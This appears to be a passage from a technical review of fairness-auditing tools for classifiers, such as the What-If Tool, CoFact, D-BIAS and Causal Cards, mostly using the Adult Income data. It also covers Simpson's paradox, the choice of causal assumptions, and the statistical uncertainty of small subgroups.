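A change counts as a flip if the classifier took the original record for a woman's and the changed one for a man's. The researchers compare the share of flips among women with the share among men, and treat a large difference as a sign of bias. In one version of the test, they also removed age, race, marital status and every column strongly correlated with a sensitive attribute, leaving six columns, including occupation and weekly hours. They conclude that models trained without sensitive attributes often still discriminate. A companion paper, *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023), ranks the columns by how closely changes in them are associated with flips, to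 identify the proxies.

The flips are good evidence that proxies remain, but weaker evidence that the model discriminates, since most high earners in the table are men. Even a model that predicted every label correctly would make most of its positive predictions for men, so records that move towards a positive prediction would tend to look more like men's.

### A decision threshold for each group

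The tool's other main function leaves the records and scores alone and changes the decision threshold. Sliders set a threshold for each group, and the confusion matrices update as they move. The analyst can also have the tool choose the thresholds, and must then say how bad each kind of error is. With r for the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, the quantity to minimise is

cost = r × FP + FN

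At the default cost ratio of 1, both errors count equally, so a single threshold chosen this way gives the highest accuracy on the loaded data. If scores are calibrated, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is r / (1 + r), where r is the cost ratio. That is 0.5 when r is 1, and 0.2 when r is 0.25, which means a missed high earner counts four times as much as a false positive.

The tool offers five strategies: one threshold for everybody, the cheapest threshold for each group separately, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy. For demographic parity between two groups, it searches as follows:

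1. It tries every threshold for one group from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01.
2. For each, it finds the threshold that brings the other group's selection rate closest to the first group's.
3. It calculates the total cost of each pair of thresholds and keeps the cheapest pair.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. The tool's documents are confusing on this point. Wexler and colleagues define the strategy as similar percentages of correct predictions among people "predicted as positive", which describes equal precision. In *Playing with AI Fairness*, an essay on the tool's website, Weinberger first describes it correctly, as approving the same share of good risks among men and women. He later says that it makes the lender wrong about approved applicants equally often for both groups, which is equal precision again. An analyst can use the confusion matrices to check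 which condition holds.

### An example with invented scores

The following scores are invented. There are 100 men and 100 women, and the scores are calibrated within each group.

| Score | Men | High earners among the men | Women | High earners among the women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 80 | 8 |

With a cost ratio of 1, three of the strategies give these results:

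| Men / women | Single threshold | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.2 | 0.75 / 0.5 |
| Selection rate | 40% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 10% |
| True positive rate | 75% / 45% | 45% / 60% | 45% / 45% |
| Errors among 200 people | 32 | 40 | 36 |

These thresholds satisfy equal opportunity without helping any women. The women's threshold stays at 0.5, while 20 men lose their positive prediction, 12 of them high earners. An analyst moving the sliders by hand might prefer to leave the men's threshold at 0.5 and lower the women's to 0.2. This also results in 36 errors and raises the women's true positive rate to 60%, but the search excludes it because the men's rate is still 75%.

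In the Adult demonstration, 97 of the 339 men and 18 of the 161 women were high earners. To reach demographic parity, the tool raised the men's threshold to about 0.75 and lowered the women's to between 0.3 and 0.4, depending on the model. Each model then selected 11% or 12% of both sexes, far below the men's base rate of 29%. One model correctly identified 12 of the 18 high-earning women (67%) but only 37 of the 97 high-earning men (38%). The other identified 11 of the women and 33 of the men. Equalizing selection rates created a large gap in true positive rates, this time to the men's disadvantage.

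The idea came from an earlier interactive page, Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, where readers set loan thresholds for two invented groups, blue and orange. The page measured success by the lender's profit.

### Limits of group thresholds

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites proofs that the best decision rule under demographic parity, or under equal true positive rates, always uses group thresholds. Equalized odds requires matching both error rates across groups, which generally means making some decisions at random, and sliders alone can't randomize decisions.

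When scores are already calibrated, choosing each group's threshold by cost alone changes little, since the lowest-cost threshold is the same for every group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a similar result with a related method on a vendor's early warning system for students, where fitting a separate correction for each group practically reproduced the ordinary calibrated model for all the well-represented groups. Two of the six adjustments in that study were based on group size alone as the sign of disadvantage, and for one attribute they helped a group that was already ahead.

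A more basic obstacle is that the decision-maker must know each person's group. A lender that doesn't record race can't apply a threshold by race, however well it worked in the tool. The law may also forbid group thresholds. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, point out that section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act places similar restrictions on credit. An analyst can still use group thresholds to see how far apart the groups' scores are, without proposing to deploy them.

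Singh and colleagues search for one threshold for everyone that balances missed cases, false alarms and the gap in true positive rates, subject to a cap on how many people the organisation can select. In the invented example, a single threshold of 0.75 would give equal opportunity, because no woman has a score of 0.6. A single threshold would give demographic parity only if it selected everyone or no one. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the cap determined the threshold in more than 80% of the configurations, so the fairness weights had little effect.

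### Reported uses

Wexler and colleagues describe three cases in which people used the tool on their own models.

A researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 records into the tool to examine a model already in production. One attribute that the researcher had expected to matter had a flat response plot for every record. A bug had been keeping that attribute from reaching the model, and no one had noticed it for some time.

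A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier measurement. The first version's predictions were almost always higher than the second's. The code that prepared the first version's training data had swapped the first and last measurements. Ordinary error figures had looked reasonable because the test data had the same fault.

In both cases, the users confirmed the problem in the code, so the tool almost certainly led them to real faults. But the tool's developers chose the cases, neither of which was about fairness, and don't say how many other users found nothing or followed a false lead.

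Students at MIT trained a linear model on records of more than 150,000 police stops in Boston between 2011 and 2015. The model predicted whether officers searched or frisked the person they stopped. For many records, the nearest counterfactual was identical apart from the date, the time and the officer's ID. The students concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race.

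The distance formula may have exaggerated the influence of the officer's ID. If a thousand officers had made equal numbers of stops, a different officer would count as a distance of only 0.001, so the search would favour records that differed in just that column. The ID probably did influence the model, but the frequency with which it was the only difference is a poor measure of how strong that influence was. The students also looked closely at records with scores near 0.5, where a small change is enough to reverse a prediction.

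They used equal opportunity to compare racial groups as well, and reported a significant disadvantage for Asian people and a slight one for Black people. Here the positive outcome is being searched, so the measure compares how often the model reproduces searches that officers made. It treats those searches as correct, but an investigation of police conduct would need to question them.

The developers also watched people use the tool. Four teams and eight individuals at their company tried an early version, and five beginners and more than 70 local practitioners attended two workshops. The developers used these sessions to shape the design. For example, users were confused when the dots rearranged every time they moved a threshold slider, so the developers replaced the dots in that view with confusion matrices and error curves. They do not report testing whether users reached correct conclusions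 about fairness.

### Maintenance since 2021

The What-If Tool still exists in 2026, but Google no longer develops it. Its latest release, version 1.8.1, dates from October 2021, according to RepositoryStats, and PAIR's *witwidget* page for the notebook package still listed that version in November 2026. In November 2022, a developer answered a request in the *What-If Tool* Google Groups forum with "We have no plans to add new features such as this". TensorBoard 2.13 labeled the tool "unsupported" and directed users to another Google program, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT). Newcomers could easily miss this, because TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* was still online in June 2026, with the Adult demonstration and no warning.

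LIT began as a tool for language models. According to PAIR's *Releases*, version 0.4 added most of the functions described here: small changes to tabular records that reverse a prediction, partial dependence plots, separate thresholds for groups, and a search for the best thresholds under demographic parity or equal opportunity. The notes called its support for tabular data "preliminary", and from version 1.1 the main additions were for text-generating models. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page says a small team is actively developing the program, but the latest package, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, came out in December 2024.

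## Separating an attribute's effect from what goes with it

When an analyst edits a person's sex in the What-If Tool, the occupation, marital status and working hours in the record stay the same. A chart comparing all women with all men, by contrast, also reflects differences in those attributes. To measure how much of a gap is due to sex itself, an analyst has to decide which other attributes to hold constant, and that decision can reverse the result.

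### Berkeley admissions and Simpson's paradox

The best-known example is the 1973 graduate admissions at Berkeley, which Friendly used for his four-fold displays. In the six largest departments, 44% of the men and 30% of the women who applied were admitted. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* and course notes from the University of Pennsylvania break these figures down by department.

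| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Their overall rate was lower because only 7% of them applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with 51% of the men. A pattern that disappears or reverses when the data are split into groups is called Simpson's paradox.

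To summarise the departments in one figure per sex, an analyst can weight both sexes' rates in the same way:

Adjusted rate for women = Σ (women's admission rate in department d) × (department d's share of all applicants)

With these weights, the admission rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania notes. The original gap of 14 points applies only to the six departments. Across the whole campus, Berkeley admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University.

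### Why the choice of split is a causal assumption

The adjusted and unadjusted figures measure different things, so the adjusted ones are not simply the correct ones. The adjusted figures help to show whether departments favoured one sex among their applicants, while the unadjusted figures show whether women who applied to these departments were less likely to get a place.

Which question matters for discrimination depends on what caused what. A confounder is an attribute that influences both of the things being compared. If doctors give a drug mainly to very ill patients, severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, so a fair comparison has to adjust for it. A mediator is an attribute through which one thing affects another. Department is a mediator here because an applicant's sex may influence the choice of department, which influences the chance of admission. Adjusting for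 a mediator removes whatever effect passes through it, so if advisers had discouraged women from applying to department A, the adjusted figures would not include that harm.

Adjusting for occupation in the Adult Income data can hide a disparity in the same way. Suppose a company has 100 men and 100 women with the same qualifications, and promotes 50 of the men but only 10 of the women to management. If 80% of managers and 10% of other staff earn above $50,000, regardless of sex, then 45% of the men and 17% of the women are high earners. An analyst who adjusts for occupation would find no gap, because men and women in the same occupation are equally likely to be high earners, even though discrimination in promotions caused the entire 28-point difference.

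Adjustment can also introduce a distortion. If women had to be more capable than men to become managers, the women in management would be more capable on average than the men. Equal incomes among managers would then mean that women were paid less than equally capable men, but the data could not show this because they have no column for ability.

Marital status is even harder to classify. Some of its link with sex comes from how the Adult table was made, since the inclusion rules removed many wives and joint tax returns may have credited husbands with two incomes. Adjusting for marital status would reduce that distortion. But the counts from Slice Finder's test imply that about 62% of the men in the table are husbands and 14% of the women are wives. If employers paid married staff more, whatever their sex, the policy would mainly benefit men in this table, and adjusting for marital status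 would also hide that disparity.

Choosing "resolving" attributes in DiscriLens is the same kind of decision. A causal graph makes such decisions explicit in a diagram, with arrows showing which attributes are assumed to influence which others. Two simpler tools try to separate an attribute's effect from other influences without a causal graph.

### CoFact's comparison with similar people

Kaul, Borland and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals*, present CoFact, a prototype that warns analysts about confounding while they explore a table. It works as follows:

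1. The analyst chooses an outcome and applies a filter, such as "sex = female". The people who match form the included subset.
2. For each of the other people, CoFact calculates the average distance to everyone in the included subset across the other attributes.
3. The closer half becomes the counterfactual subset, and the more distant half becomes the excluded subset.
4. The tool plots the outcome for all three.

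If women's outcomes differ from those of men who are otherwise similar, and those men's outcomes resemble other men's, sex appears to matter. If women and the similar men have much the same outcomes and the other men's differ from both, the explanation probably lies in the other attributes.

CoFact's developers also classify filters by the difference between the included and counterfactual subsets. For a categorical outcome, they use the Hellinger distance, whose standard formula is

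distance = √(1 − Σ √(pᵥ × qᵥ))

where pᵥ and qᵥ are the shares of the two subsets with outcome v. They call a filter weak if the distance is 0.40 or less and strong if it is 0.60 or more. On 1,500 COMPAS records with reoffending as the outcome, a high score for violent risk was a weak filter (0.33), and being female was a strong one (0.69).

The reported distance of 0.69 for sex is hard to accept, because the standard formula gives that value only when the rates are roughly as far apart as 5% and 90%. CoFact may calculate it differently. Under the standard formula, the cut-offs would also be far too high for the Adult data. In the D-BIAS sample, 12% of women and 31% of men are high earners, but the distance is only 0.17, which would count as weak on CoFact's scale before any adjustment.

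Kaul and colleagues tested the display on 30 people, half of whom saw only two groups, the included people and everyone else, without the counterfactual subset. Participants rated their confidence that the filter influenced the outcome on a seven-point scale. For weak filters, average confidence was 3.26 with the counterfactual subset and 4.32 without it. For strong filters, the difference was not significant. When the control group repeated the violent-risk task with the counterfactual subset, their confidence fell from 5.33 to 3.13. The display made people more cautious, but the study judged their answers against CoFact's own categories and did not test whether the filters labelled strong were really causes.

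CoFact's main weakness for a fairness question is that it matches people on all the other attributes, including mediators. On the Adult data, it would compare women with men in similar occupations, which could hide the discrimination in the promotion example. Several participants asked to choose the attributes themselves. The fixed 50% split is also a problem. About 62% of the men in the table are husbands, so the "similar" half of the men would have to include some husbands, although almost no woman in the table has that value.

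Later work changed the terms, so that in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (2024), "excluded" means everyone outside the filter and "remainder" means the less similar people among them. The remainder is necessary for interpreting the comparison, but five experts interviewed for *Beyond Correlation* (2024) said they did not easily understand why they should look at it.

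### Impact charts on census data

Vengroff (2024), in *Impact Charts*, estimates the contribution of each attribute with the help of predictive models. The charts use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average outcome among the attributes:

prediction = average outcome + impact of attribute 1 + … + impact of attribute m

An attribute's impact is the change in the prediction when its value is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the attributes. Vengroff trains 50 gradient boosted models, each on a random 80% of the data. A chart shows one attribute's value on the horizontal axis and its impact on the vertical. Grey dots show the impact in each of the 50 models, and a green dot shows their average.

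The data are census figures for neighbourhoods, whereas the Adult table holds records of individuals. In DeKalb County, Georgia, the models predicted evictions per 100 renting households from income and nine measures of racial and ethnic make-up. The Black share of renters mostly lowered the prediction by 10 to 15 evictions where it was below 20%, and usually raised it by more than 10 where it was above 90%. Its impact ranged over about ±15 evictions, compared with ±5 for income, from which Vengroff concludes that the Black share matters three times as much.

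That ratio describes the models and is weaker evidence about the causes of eviction. The shares of the seven racial groups add up to 100%, so a neighbourhood with a higher share of Black renters has a lower combined share of the other groups. The models could use either the Black share or the other groups' shares to capture the same pattern, and adding or removing a column could change the ratio. Neighbourhood figures also can't show whether the renters who faced eviction were Black.

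The grey dots show how much the estimates vary between samples. In Los Angeles, a white share below about 24% had no positive impact on home values in any of the 50 models. This agreement makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a missing confounder, because all 50 models lack the same attributes. Vengroff is more cautious about a third case, access to supermarkets in New York. Car ownership had the largest impact there, but Vengroff writes that this "does not imply causality".

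Mediators are a problem here too. In the promotion example, a model could predict income well from occupation alone. The impact of sex would then be zero, and the chart for sex would be a flat line.

### How D-BIAS draws a causal graph

Ghai and Mueller built D-BIAS so that an analyst could see the assumed causes and change them. The tool begins with the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which derives a graph from the data:

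1. It connects every pair of attributes.
2. It removes a connection if the two attributes are statistically independent, either in the whole table or among people with the same values of certain other attributes.
3. It applies rules to turn the remaining connections into arrows where it can.

Suppose sex and age are unrelated in the whole table but related among people with the same working hours. This suggests that both influence hours, so the algorithm draws arrows from sex and age to hours. The algorithm can't determine every direction this way. If sex influences occupation and occupation influences income, sex and income will be independent among people in the same occupation. They would also be independent if both arrows were reversed, so the algorithm would leave these connections without a direction.

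The PC algorithm also assumes that the table includes every common cause of any two attributes. This is implausible for the Adult data, which have no columns for ability, inherited wealth or parents' education.

D-BIAS then estimates the strength of the arrows. It models each attribute y as a linear function of its parents, the attributes with arrows pointing to it:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Each x is a parent, its β is the strength of the arrow, and ε is the intercept. If y is categorical, the tool fits a multinomial logit model, which gives a probability for each category. Thicker arrows have larger standardised coefficients. Green arrows are positive, red ones are negative, and orange lines have no direction yet.

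The analyst can now correct the graph by adding, deleting or reversing arrows and by giving directions to the orange lines. After each change, D-BIAS displays the difference in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that balances fit against complexity:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of coefficients, n is the number of records, and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. A lower score is better. With 3,000 records, each extra coefficient adds about 8 to the score, so a new arrow is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than that. The tool draws a green bar when the score falls and a red one when it rises.

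A green bar means that the equations describe the data better. It doesn't show that an arrow points the right way, because two graphs with opposite arrows can fit equally well. When their scores differ, this may be because a straight line fits one direction better than the other.

### Correcting the Adult graph

On the 3,000-person Adult sample, the algorithm left seven connections without a direction. Ghai and Mueller chose directions from general knowledge, such as from education to income, and the bar turned green each time. They also reversed two arrows that seemed wrong, one from capital gain to education and the other from marital status to gender. They reversed the second because marriage cannot determine someone's sex.

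The reversed arrow is not convincing either. Marriages at the time joined one man and one woman, so sex should have had little effect on the chance of being married. The link arose at least partly from the table's inclusion rules, so an arrow in either direction misrepresents it. Ghai and Mueller attribute the link to sampling bias, but the graph cannot represent this because an arrow can only mean that one attribute influences another.

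With the corrected graph, the tool listed four paths from gender to income. Two began with the arrow to marital status, one with the arrow to work class and one with the arrow to weekly hours. None went directly to income. Ghai and Mueller consider a direct path from a protected attribute to the outcome always unfair, but leave the analyst to judge each indirect path. They considered it acceptable for hours to influence income but not for gender to influence hours or work class. They therefore deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, work class and hours, which cut all four paths.

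### How D-BIAS generates new records

Deleting an arrow makes D-BIAS create a new version of the data. It generates new values for the attribute the arrow pointed to and for everything further along the paths, and copies the other columns unchanged. The formula for a new value is

y = Σ αᵢβᵢxᵢ + ε + Σ (1 − αᵢ)βᵢrᵢ

The analyst controls αᵢ with a slider. A value of 1 leaves the arrow as it is, 0 deletes it, and 2 doubles its strength. The term rᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the parent xᵢ.

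As an invented example, suppose gender is the only parent of weekly hours, with 1 for men and 0 for women, and the fitted equation is

hours = 36 + 6 × gender

Men then work 42 hours on average and women 36. The sample is 70% male, so the random number has a mean of 0.7. The slider has these effects:

| Setting | Formula for hours | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (α = 1) | 36 + 6 × gender | 42 | 36 |
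| Halved (α = 0.5) | 36 + 3 × gender + 3r | 41.1 | 38.1 |
| Deleted (α = 0) | 36 + 6r | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Doubled (α = 2) | 36 + 12 × gender − 6r | 43.8 | 31.8 |

The overall average is 40.2 hours in every row because the random term replaces what the slider removes. Without the random term, deleting the only arrow to an attribute would give everyone the same value for that attribute.

Finally, the tool rescales the new values in each numeric column to restore the original mean and standard deviation. For a categorical column, it repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to bring the category sizes close to the originals, then gives each person the most probable category.

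In the Adult case, income lies at the end of all four paths, so D-BIAS replaces people's recorded incomes as well. The analyst did not alter any arrow pointing to income, so the formula for income has no random term. Each person receives the income label that the formula makes more likely given their other attributes. Someone who earned $60,000 in an occupation and household where few people earned that much could become a low earner in the new table.

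### The Adult results and the labels behind them

In the new data, the share of women earning more than $50,000 rose from 12% to 21%, and the gap between women and men fell from 19 percentage points to 6. Ghai and Mueller compared logistic regressions trained on the new data and on the original data, both without gender as an input.

| Measure | Original data | D-BIAS data | Labels used for the D-BIAS column |
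|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 75% | Original incomes |
| F1 score | 0.69 | 0.63 | Original incomes |
| Gap in share of high earners | 19.3 points | 6.2 points | Simulated incomes |
| Individual bias | 17.9% | 4.8% | Simulated incomes |
| Gap in accuracy | 14.4 points | 0.9 points | Not stated |
| Gap in false negative rate | 18.0 points | 2.3 points | Not stated |
| Gap in false positive rate | 22.5 points | 1.9 points | Not stated |
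| Data distortion | 0% | 12% | Does not apply |

The fall from 19 to 6 points is a change in the labels that D-BIAS generated, so it doesn't show that a model treats real women and men more equally. Individual bias, the average share of a person's nearest neighbours who have a different label, was bound to fall once an equation assigned the labels, because similar people then tend to receive the same one.

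The changes in the error rates would be better evidence if Ghai and Mueller had measured them against people's original incomes. If they used the simulated incomes, the small gaps show only that the regression reproduces the simulation about equally well for both sexes.

An accuracy of 75% is no better than predicting a low income for everyone in this sample, but the F1 score shows that the model does identify some high earners. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so a model that never predicts a high income scores zero. If Ghai and Mueller calculated F1 for high earners, as is usual, the figures imply that the model trained on the new data finds about 84% of high earners and misclassifies 28% of low earners. The model trained on the original data finds 79% and misclassifies 17%. Most of the lost accuracy is therefore due to extra false positives.

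Distortion measures how far the new records are from the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100%. It averages the differences over all columns and people. In a table with 14 columns, a distortion of 12% is equivalent to completely changing between one and two columns for each person.

Anyone who wants to use a model trained on the new data faces a more serious difficulty. Deleting the arrow from gender to marital status makes the two unrelated in the training records, but the model can still learn that married people earn more, and marital status will still be related to gender among the real people it later assesses. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 45% of married people and 7% of everyone else. In the new data, it would select women and men at the same rate. But if the people it assesses are like those in the Adult table, where 62% of men and 14% of women are married, it would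 select 31% of the men and 12% of the women, which brings back the full original gap.

Before relying on the 6-point figure, an auditor would need to check whether this happens by running a test on original records, with their original marital status and incomes.

Deleting suspect arrows does not always close the gap in the simulated labels. On COMPAS, Ghai and Mueller removed the arrows from race to prior offences and to charge degree, but the gap in reoffending between Black and white defendants fell only from 12 points to 11. They suggest that part of a disparity can remain because of missing proxies or overly simple linear equations.

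### Using the same controls to widen the gap

The analyst can also weaken an arrow instead of deleting it. Ghai and Mueller deleted the arrow from gender to marital status but weakened the arrow from gender to work class by 25% and the one to hours by 75%. The gap was then 9 points, and the data were distorted by 11%, almost as much as with full deletion.

The same slider can strengthen an arrow. When Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income, the share of high earners fell to 1% among women and rose to 38% among men. This widened the gap from 19 percentage points to 37.

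BIC doesn't protect against this, because removing an unfair influence also worsens the graph's fit to the original data. Ghai and Mueller rely on choosing users responsibly and on a log that highlights altered arrows, so that someone can hold the user accountable. The log would show a doubled arrow, but it would be less useful against a biased analyst who left an unfair arrow unchanged, a form of misuse that Ghai and Mueller also mention.

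The 6-point and 37-point results come from the same 3,000 people and differ only because of the user's changes. Even when the user is honest, readers can't interpret a chart of the new data without a record of those changes and the reasons for them.

### Silva and the limits of a single graph

An earlier tool, Silva (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2020), also shows a causal graph learned from the data but does not generate new records. The analyst chooses which attributes a model may use and marks some of them as sensitive. Silva highlights the attributes that may have influenced a sensitive one, and bar charts compare five fairness measures across models and sets of attributes. In an imagined case, an analyst expects sex to influence reoffending directly but finds an arrow from sex to prior offences and another from prior offences to reoffending.

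Yan and colleagues call a dataset causally fair if no path leads from a protected attribute to the outcome. By that standard, a missing arrow in the causal graph can make a dataset look fair. The algorithm might have omitted the arrow because the influence doesn't exist, because the sample was too small to detect it, or because the algorithm's assumptions were wrong.

### Three algorithms and three graphs of the Adult data

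Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, show how much the choice of algorithm affects the results. They used three algorithms to look for paths to income from race, sex, age and marital status in the same columns of the Adult data.

| Algorithm | How it works | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Tests which attributes are independent | Sex influences income directly and through marital status, relationship, work class and hours |
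| Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) | Adds and removes arrows to improve a score for fit | Sex influences income directly, and there is no path from race |
| Fast Causal Inference (FCI) | Tests independence, but allows for common causes missing from the table | Only marital status has a path to income whose arrows all have a definite direction |

An analyst who used only GES might report that race has no causal influence on income. With FCI, the same analyst could not confirm that race, sex or age influences income. No path from any of the four attributes was fully directed in all three graphs.

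The FCI result is the weakest finding but probably the most realistic given the data. Its blanks mean the direction is unresolved, whereas an absent path in the GES graph means the method found none. Neither is evidence that race had no influence on people's earnings in 1994. Zanna and colleagues point out that the table does not directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education and jobs.

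Even the same algorithm can produce different graphs. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income in their graph but not in the D-BIAS graph. Differences in the sample, the columns or the independence test could explain this. At the significance level Ghai and Mueller chose (0.01), a simple test on 3,000 people can detect correlations above about 0.05, while the same test on the full table would detect correlations a quarter of that size. Whether the direct arrow exists matters for the D-BIAS case because its three deletions would not have removed it.

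Zanna and colleagues consider some of the three graphs more credible than others. Basic knowledge can rule out some arrows, such as any from marital status to sex, and further data or expert advice may rule out others. Still, their demonstration shows that the result of a single run is too fragile to settle whether a protected attribute affects income.

### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues propose that analysts attach a short document, the Causal Card, to any causal claim about fairness. It has six parts:

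- the decision at issue and the exact claim
- the graph or graphs considered, and where they came from
- the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion
- whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives
- the status of the claim: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
- the action that the organisation takes in response

The status applies to one claim, not to a whole graph, since the evidence may be strong for one arrow and weak for another in the same graph. Zanna and colleagues want to prevent a result about an analysis, such as "no race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification," from turning into a claim about the world, such as "race does not affect income," as it passes from analysts to managers and regulators.

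The example card for the Adult data lists the three graphs, the missing social causes and the columns whose role is open to dispute, including education and occupation. It gives the status as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and includes advice against using any single graph to claim that a discriminatory path does or does not exist.

A card for the D-BIAS case could record that the analyst reversed the arrow from marital status to gender, and that the 6-point gap refers to simulated incomes. It would also need a label for the claim that sex influences income only through other attributes. The label "stable" would be hard to defend, since PC and GES both produced a direct arrow from sex to income in Zanna and colleagues' comparison.

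An analyst cannot tell from the card which graph is right, and Zanna and colleagues offer no general rule for deciding which alternatives are plausible enough to include. An analyst could make a claim look stable by comparing only similar graphs, although the card would show which graphs were compared. The Adult card is an illustration, and Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether analysts can fill in such cards reliably or whether decision-makers would take notice of them.

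## Small groups and repeated comparisons

An analyst needs to know whether chance could have produced a gap before asking what caused it. If a model is right for 31 of 44 people, its accuracy for those 44 is 70.5%, but its accuracy for similar people could be quite different. In a small group, chance can produce a gap even when the model works as well for that group as for others, and it can also hide a real gap. Comparing many groups makes it more likely that at least one gap is due to chance.

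### How much 44 people can tell

The 44 married daughters in the FairVis example show the problem. Suppose the network was right for 31 of them (an invented figure). A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval is a version that works reasonably well for small groups:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

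Here p is the observed share, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 31 correct out of 44, this gives (0.748 ± 0.142) / 1.087.

| Measure | Count | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 31 of 44 | 70.5% | 56% to 82% |
| Accuracy | 3,100 of 4,400 | 70.5% | 69% to 72% |
| True positive rate | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22% to 78% |

With only 44 people, the network's accuracy for women like these could be anywhere from just above 50% to nearly its overall 85%. With a hundred times as many people, this interval would be about a tenth as wide.

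True positive rates are even less certain, as the last row shows, because they are calculated only from the group's high earners. Fewer than 20% of the 44 women had the positive label, so there were at most eight high earners among them. For the same reason, Ding and colleagues got much wider intervals for equal opportunity when they raised the income threshold, which left few high earners.

A gap between two groups combines the uncertainty of both. In the What-If Tool's demonstration of demographic parity, one model found 12 of 18 high-earning women and 37 of 97 high-earning men, a gap of 29 percentage points. The Wilson intervals are 44% to 84% for the women and 29% to 48% for the men. Because they overlap, an analyst might conclude that the gap could easily be zero. But that would require the women's true rate to be near the bottom of its range and the men's to be near the top of theirs,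 which is unlikely. Newcombe's method, which Ding and colleagues used for demographic parity, calculates an interval for the gap itself:

lower limit = gap − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper limit = gap + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

The women's observed rate is p₁, with limits l₁ and u₁, and the men's is p₂, with limits l₂ and u₂. These give a gap of between 4 and 48 points, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

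### Groups too small to show a gap

Some groups are too small for any result to be evidence of a disadvantage. Suppose a model gives 90% of all people an unfavourable prediction. All ten members of a group would then get one by chance 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate that such a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions, before a test at the 5% level can detect a disadvantage. They call the range below this limit the "no-power" zone. Their model for the Adult Income data gave about 20% of people a favourable prediction, so by similar arithmetic the limit would be roughly 17 members.

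They also compared two ways of calculating intervals on the Adult data, the usual large-sample formula and a Bayesian method. The Bayesian method starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates this with the observed counts, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. The table gives the group's selection rate minus everyone else's, in percentage points.

| Group | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
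|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The large-sample formula greatly understates the uncertainty for the two girls because it estimates uncertainty from the variation within the group, and their two predictions are identical. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use this formula only if there are at least 30 selected and 30 unselected people both inside and outside the group.

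A fixed cut-off does not solve the problem. A rule that flagged every gap above 10 points picked out small groups whose intervals included zero and missed a large group whose smaller gap was statistically clear.

Size filters remove much of this noise, but they also hide small minorities. Setting FairVis's slider to 50 would hide the married daughters. A minimum of 1% of the Adult table would hide everyone whose race is "Other", since they make up only 0.83%. Debelak sets the minimum subgroup size for FairTree's fluctuation test at 10 people. Whatever the limit, someone looking at the filtered chart could easily assume that the hidden groups have no problem.

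*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" to mean the point at which statistical uncertainty becomes larger than the gap being measured. When a group is that small, a test will usually miss a real gap, so it would be better to keep the group on the chart and mark it as unresolved.

The same paper proposes a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Black people in the table above would have an excess of 9.7 points, and the 12 older men would have none. Averaging the scores over all subgroups gives a single figure for a model. This keeps noise out of the average, but testing on fewer people tends to make a model look less biased, because it widens the intervals and so lowers the scores.

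### Fifty false alarms in a thousand

Interactive tools let users compare many groups quickly. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) describes a small study in which people explored census data with such a tool. Every participant found several apparent insights within minutes.

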